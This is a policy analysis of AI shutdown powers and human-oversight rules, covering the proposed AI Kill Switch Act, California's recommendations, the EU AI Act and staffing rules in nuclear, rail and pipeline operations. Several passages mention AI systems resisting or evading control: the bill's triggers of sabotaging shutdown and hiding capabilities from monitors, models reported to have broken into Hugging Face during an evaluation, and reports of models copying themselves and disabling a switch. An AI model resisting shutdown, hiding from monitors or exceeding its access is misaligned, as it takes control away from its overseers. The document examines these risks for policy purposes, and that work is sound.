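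Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that sessions in progress failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Companies using Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost access to it, and more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Nadia Kadhim warned in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that such restrictions could have serious consequences for European hospitals, energy providers and banks. The June withdrawal was only a limited test of that risk, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and few organisations could have built essential work around it.

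The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly when it cooperates and the model does not resist. It also shows how a narrow order can lead to a worldwide shutdown. A company can limit a restriction to particular users, regions or tasks only if it has already built a way to tell them apart.

### When the shutdown is the outage

If Fable 5 had been running pumps or dispatching ambulances for two years, withdrawing it without notice could have done more harm than the flaw that prompted the order. Suppose 40 unstaffed sites use the same model to manage their cooling, and a supervisor needs 15 minutes to return each site to conventional controls. Five supervisors would need two hours to switch all 40, but a dense hall can overheat in minutes. A shutdown order affects all the sites at once, so each one needs a fallback that takes over automatically.

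Stopping a very large model could also disturb the grid, as the data centres in Virginia did, because its chips' power use would fall sharply almost at once. An operator who had to shed 1,000 megawatts could do it in ten steps, five minutes apart, which would take 45 minutes. Whoever orders the shutdown would have to allow for that time.

An official deciding whether to shut down a model has to weigh the outage against the danger. If the official looks only at expected cost, shutting down is worthwhile when:

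> *p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

An official should shut down an AI model if the expected harm prevented is greater than the cost of the outage. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause $10 billion of harm, a shutdown would prevent half of it, and the outage would cost $200 million. The official should then act if the danger is more than 4% likely to be real, because 4% of $5 billion is $200 million. If the model's users had tested backups in place and the outage cost only $20 million, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. Good fallbacks therefore make a kill switch more useful, because officials can justify using it on weaker evidence.

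Nobody has agreed how much evidence of a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study published almost a year before the Fable 5 order, found no clear thresholds. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and governments had no shared way to analyse one. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Containment might fail altogether if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the danger.

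Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that governments keep track of computing resources. They also want developers to prepare quick, flexible containment measures and to practise escalation in regular exercises. Several American proposals in 2026 were meant to fill some of these gaps.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9917), is the most detailed of them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The provisions described here come from a text dated 13 July, which Lieu's office published.

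The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and took in at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would revise the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

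These thresholds would cover the largest developers but leave out most of the AI that runs physical plant. A small specialised controller like BCOOLER would not be covered because it would cost far too little to develop. Nor would a water company that used a covered model to run its pumps, since it sells water, not access to the model. A developer that only published a model's files for download might not be covered either, depending on how officials read "similar mechanism".

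Covered companies would have to be able to do four things: stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would report serious incidents within 15 days. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated set of measures to match the severity and urgency of the risk:

1. Slow the system down, or limit its users or computing power.
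2. Disable or restrict one of its capabilities.
3. Suspend it.
4. Shut it down.
5. Move whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The last measure is out of place in a list ordered by severity, but for infrastructure it should come before the others, because an operator can switch safely to an earlier version only if it has tested its equipment with that version.

The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any one of these would count:

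- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, a situation that the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

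The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that acts against instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure", changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own files without permission. None of these examples requires a minimum amount of damage, so an agent that pursued its own goal at a power station could trigger an order before anyone was hurt. Even the bill's $100 million threshold for unintended conduct is about a fourteenth of the threshold Apollo Research uses to separate deviation from bounded loss of control.

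Neither of the events that prompted the bill clearly meets these criteria. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anadolu Agency points out that the Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation, and the bill generally excludes testing. The sponsors could answer that testing is no longer controlled once a model leaves the test environment. The Fable 5 case probably involved no covered incident, because Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm and the fear was of what users might do with the model.

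The bill requires the Secretary to consider "the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure" when writing the rules on companies' capabilities. For emergency orders, it requires only that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company that receives an order must notify users where practicable, but the bill sets no minimum warning time, so a hospital or utility could learn of a shutdown after it has happened.

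A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, silence would count as refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Officials could inspect sites and records to check that the company had obeyed the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily income. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily income, which might not stop a company determined to keep its system running.

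### Other federal bills and California's proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave companies in control of it. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a committee to study the question, but Kennedy refused because it would cause delay. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

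The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write standards for finding every AI agent on a network, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply them, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. This bill comes closest to addressing the problems at PocketOS and Amazon, though a private company with no federal contracts could ignore the standards.

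In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would let state officials order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would apply at once unless a court suspended it at the developer's request. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is for cases where a company refuses to act. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

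Unlike the federal bill's emergency power, California's would let officials act before an incident. This is an advantage if the danger is a model copying itself, because a shutdown switch is of little use once it has done so. But the power relies more on officials' judgement of what might happen.

| Proposal | Who could order or carry out a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security orders, the company carries out | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
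| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate on 16 September, House bill introduced on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent is on | Introduced in the House on 9 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials order, the company carries out | Not binding, legislation needed |

The federal bills will lapse unless they become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". In 2024, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required shutdown capabilities, according to the California Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed it, as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible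 Harms’* reports.

### Objections to compulsory switches

Some critics think a compulsory switch would fail when people most needed it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

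The June withdrawal weakens the objection about speed, because Anthropic acted on the day it received the order, even though no law had been written for the purpose. The objection about copies is stronger, because the switch has to work before a model escapes. But an ordinary malfunction in a hosted model is the likelier emergency, and it need not involve copies.

Thierer also expects a compulsory kill switch to do harm by giving companies a "false baseline of safety", a minimum that they would meet and then stop trying to exceed. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would not make AI secure but would establish an emergency baseline. Guccione's argument is stronger for organisations that deploy agents, since the Kiteworks survey suggests that most don't yet have even the minimum. It is harder to judge whether a rule would hold back the few developers that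 already exceed it.

A recent case supports the fear of misuse, if Anthropic's account is right that the government took a model away from users worldwide over abilities that other models also had. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up competing for regulators' favour. Lieu's office instead takes the case to show that officials had to use an export law "awkwardly" because no proper law existed. Anthropic, whose position is between the two, thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

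H.R. 9917 would improve on the export order by defining the triggers and requiring a report to Congress after each order. It would help a wrongly shut-down company less. The company would have 48 hours to petition and the Secretary would have five days to answer, so a mistaken order could last a week before a court had reason to review it. Customers who depended on the model would have no right of appeal.

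## Laws that require human oversight or a minimum number of staff

An order to shut down a model or a site is useful only if somebody is on duty to carry it out. Some laws require the makers and users of an AI system to keep it under human oversight. Others require a company to keep a set number of qualified people on duty or to show that it can manage with fewer.

### The EU's rules on AI systems

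The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, the introductory notes that guide its interpretation, give as examples fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure.

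The Act's recitals describe a safety component as something that protects infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. On that reading, a cooling controller like BCOOLER would probably not be high-risk, because running the chillers is part of the building's normal operation. However, the Act's formal definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so a regulator could argue that a controller able to overheat a data hall is high-risk.

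Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- bring the system to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar

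Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to be on site or limits how many systems one person may oversee, so a supervisor in a remote operations centre could satisfy both. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act does require at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

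The Act has wide exemptions. It does not cover military and national-security systems, and it does not count a component used only for cybersecurity as a safety component. A provider can also conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists critical infrastructure among the uses for which the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI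 Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write the technical standards that companies will use to comply. For now, an operator's main duty under the Act is to support its staff's understanding of the AI they use.

Systems already in service when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment clarified this grace period, which applies only if at least one unit reached the market in time. A controller that a utility installs in 2027 could therefore run for many years without having to meet Article 14.

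South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies AI used in energy supply, drinking-water production, nuclear facilities and transport as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Companies must arrange human management and supervision of these systems, but the law sets no number of supervisors. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

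### Montana's shutdown duty and what replaced it

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing. The bill as introduced, *Senate Bill No. 212* (Montana Legislature, 2025), also included a shutdown duty for infrastructure. The version that became law is *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025).

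| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
| Shutdown | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Fallback | The operator must have a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review and test it every year | No duty |
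| Risk policy | The operator must have one, including the fallback | The operator must write a reasonable one after deploying the system, considering a recognised framework |

The operator may therefore switch the system on before writing the policy. The section sets no deadline or penalty, and a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. It also cites an AI standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001.

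Montana's law may not cover many controllers. According to Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), AI is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the definitions do not say what makes a decision consequential. Other states' AI laws use the phrase for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The definitions also exclude chatbots that give information or recommendations under an acceptable use policy, which could exempt a language model that advises control-room staff.

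MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* says the change softened the original bill. The amendment may also constrain later rules. Under the Act, restrictions on computing must serve a compelling government interest. The first draft listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the enacted text lists only the development of a risk policy. The list is not exhaustive, but an agency that wanted to require a shutdown capability would now have to show that the requirement serves a compelling interest.

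### Operators in nuclear control rooms

US regulations set the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift at a conventional nuclear power station. A single reactor needs two senior operators and two operators while it is running. A senior operator must always be in the control room, and a licensed person must always be at the controls. Filling these four posts around the clock takes about 17 people working ordinary hours, before allowing for holidays and training.

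The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted these numbers in 1983, after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Conventional reactors can require operators to act correctly during an accident, and a person busy with the controls may lose track of the plant's overall condition.

Designers of small reactors argue that this reasoning does not fit their plants, which may cool themselves without pumps or operators. The NRC's optional new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It replaces the fixed numbers with a staffing plan that the company proposes and the NRC approves.

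| | Older rules | Part 53, reactor that relies on operators for safety | Part 53, "self-reliant" reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on shift | Regulations fix it | Company proposes, NRC approves | Company proposes, NRC approves |
| Licensing | NRC examines and licenses each operator | Company may run the examination, NRC licenses each operator | A general licence covers anyone who completes the approved training |
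| Medical requirements | Yes | Yes | No specific ones |

eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, part of the online code of federal regulations, sets out the test for the last column. The plant must meet its safety limits in an accident without anybody acting. No credible human mistake may disable its safety features, and no credible equipment failure may require someone to operate them by hand. In its replies to public comments, NRC (2026) explained that the key question is whether safety relies on the operator, however autonomous the plant is. Self-reliant plants "may or may not be continuously staffed".

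The NRC's *Part 53* lists remote operation as one of its main features. One person can hold a licence for several reactors at different sites if the same company runs them all. The draft required operators of self-reliant plants, but not operators of plants that depend more on them, to be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were. After a commenter pointed this out, the NRC extended the requirement to both kinds of plant.

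The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to put a time limit in the Part 53 test, such as 72 hours or seven days without human action, so that more designs would qualify. The NRC refused, saying that an arbitrary limit would not prove that the plant could reach a safe end state unaided. It also rejected a proposal to require one manager on every shift with authority over all operations, calling it overly restrictive. Part 53 is too new to have an operating record, so the test relies on analysis of designs.

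### Two people on a train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a decision on the current crew rule by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Some railways have since moved to one-person crews.

Regulators took up the question of minimum train crews after July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and the fires killed 47 people. The accident is weaker evidence for requiring a second crew member than it seems, because the train rolled away with nobody aboard after the engineer had parked it for the night. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident.

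The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019, because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA adopted a two-person rule in 2024. It still had no statistics showing that one-person crews were more dangerous, so the change was largely in who had the burden of proof. Since 2024, large railways that want to run trains with one person, and any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo that way, have had to show that this would be "as safe or safer" than using two.

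The FRA gave several reasons for keeping two-person crews. A second person can apply hand brakes and fix faults away from the cab, catch the engineer's mistakes, and act if the engineer falls ill or asleep. Some trains are now nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. That rise is a reason for caution, but most trains still had two people, so it does not show that smaller crews caused the accidents.

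The final rule was looser than the FRA's 2022 proposal, which would have banned one-person crews on trains with hazardous cargo. After notifying the FRA, smaller railways can continue long-established one-person operations or start new ones without hazardous cargo. Some special operations are exempt. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026) gives notice of a request from First Coast Railroad in April.

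eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) sets conditions that would suit other workplaces with one person or none. A railway running one-person trains must have written procedures for a derailment, a hazardous release, a disabled train, illness of the lone crew member, and a request from emergency services to clear a blocked road crossing. It must state its expected response times and when it will start a search if it loses radio contact. The locomotive needs an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding.

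In August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. It held that the FRA had given sufficient reasons and that an agency does not need "gold-standard quantitative data" before it acts. Showing that the FRA acted lawfully takes less evidence than showing that a second person makes trains safer. The railways also complained that the FRA had ignored the wages they could have saved. The court discounted those costs partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

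### Pipeline control rooms

US pipeline rules regulate controllers' workload but have never set how many controllers a company must have. Congress ordered rules on controllers' fatigue in 2006, after accident investigators criticised how pipeline control rooms detected and handled leaks. The resulting 2009 regulations require each company to limit controllers' hours and to schedule shifts that leave time for eight hours of continuous sleep. At least once a year, the company must check that its controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms, and must test its plan for running the pipeline manually. Operators of smaller gas systems have to follow only some of these rules.

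An accident in July 2010, before companies had to comply, shows why the regulator looked beyond the number of staff. An Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. The control room was staffed, but the controllers wrongly thought gaps in the oil column were causing the alarms, and they restarted the pumps twice. The leak continued for 17 hours, until someone from a local gas company reported it. More controllers with the same misunderstanding might have made the same mistake.

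Because there is no minimum crew size, a company can reduce its crew without asking permission if its own workload review supports the change. An inspector can check that the review exists, but may find it hard to judge whether the remaining controllers could handle a burst pipe and a software failure at the same time.

### The legal status of data centres

Britain, the EU and the United States set no national minimum number of staff for data centres, even where the law treats them as critical infrastructure. They differ mainly in how far the law treats them that way.

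| | Are data centres critical infrastructure? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, since September 2024 | Government support in emergencies. Ministers introduced a bill in November 2025 to regulate the security of larger sites |
| EU | Yes, for companies that sell data-centre services | Cybersecurity, backup and incident-reporting duties, mostly under a directive called NIS2 |
| US | Not as a sector of their own | They fall mainly under the information technology and communications sectors, with no general operating rules |

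The EU's directive on critical infrastructure lists data-centre providers but exempts them from its main resilience duties, because NIS2 covers them. The AI Act uses the same list to define critical digital infrastructure, so its high-risk rules will probably not cover data centres that companies run only for themselves. Montana defines critical facilities by a list elsewhere in the Montana Code Annotated, which includes power plants, water treatment works, ports and steel mills but does not name data centres.

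Other rules affect data-centre staffing only indirectly. Some cities require a certified engineer for large boilers or refrigeration plant in any building, and New York's fire department issues such certificates. The Uptime Institute recommends one or two qualified operators on site at all hours for businesses that need high availability, but this is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract. The December 2025 joint guidance, NERC's draft standards and the American shutdown bills do not set crew sizes for buildings.

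### Fixed numbers or proof of performance

A fixed minimum number of staff is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to count, but it can remain in place after the need for it has gone. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler, and many American crews kept one on diesel engines that had no boiler to tend, partly because of union agreements and state "full-crew" laws. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let railways abolish about 90% of firemen's posts on freight and yard diesels. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from the campaign group National Taxpayers Union, makes a similar complaint about today's rule, arguing that one-person trains have run safely and that no substantial data justify requiring a second crew member.

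BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, wants Congress to write the two-person minimum into law. The FRA could then not reverse it again, but it would also be harder to change if the technology improved. The union has a stake in keeping the jobs and the railways in saving on wages, and neither has much accident data to support its case.

Performance rules avoid requiring idle staff, but compliance is hard to check. If a small railway averages one accident every five years and switching to one-person crews doubles the rate, it would still have about a 41% chance of having at most one accident in the next five years, so its record could easily look normal. Serious data-centre failures are even rarer, which makes a change in their rate harder to detect.

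Regulators therefore depend on the company's own analysis, which may leave out the fault that eventually occurs. Before the Sydney outage, a review of Microsoft's design might have counted on the chillers restarting automatically and concluded that nobody was needed on the roof. The NRC's test is stricter because the company must also show that no credible equipment failure would require manual action, but somebody still has to decide whether a missing restart signal counts as a credible failure. A commenter on Part 53 objected that individual staffing plans are ambiguous and make it hard for states and the public to understand what staffing a company has promised. The NRC answered that the plans will be public.

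Timed drills would make performance rules easier to enforce. The pipeline regulations already require yearly tests of manual operation, and Montana's first draft would have required yearly tests of the fallback. A regulator could time a data centre's normal night crew as it restarts the chillers. A small hall might pass with a technician on call nearby, but a dense one could pass only with automatic equipment. A law requiring two people on site would not help the dense hall pass.

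Drills cover only the failures that planners have thought of, and people are on site partly to handle the others. A rule could combine the two approaches, as the train rule does, by setting a default number of staff and letting companies go below it if they can justify it. Data centres have no such default, so in most places an operator can leave a site unstaffed without asking a regulator.
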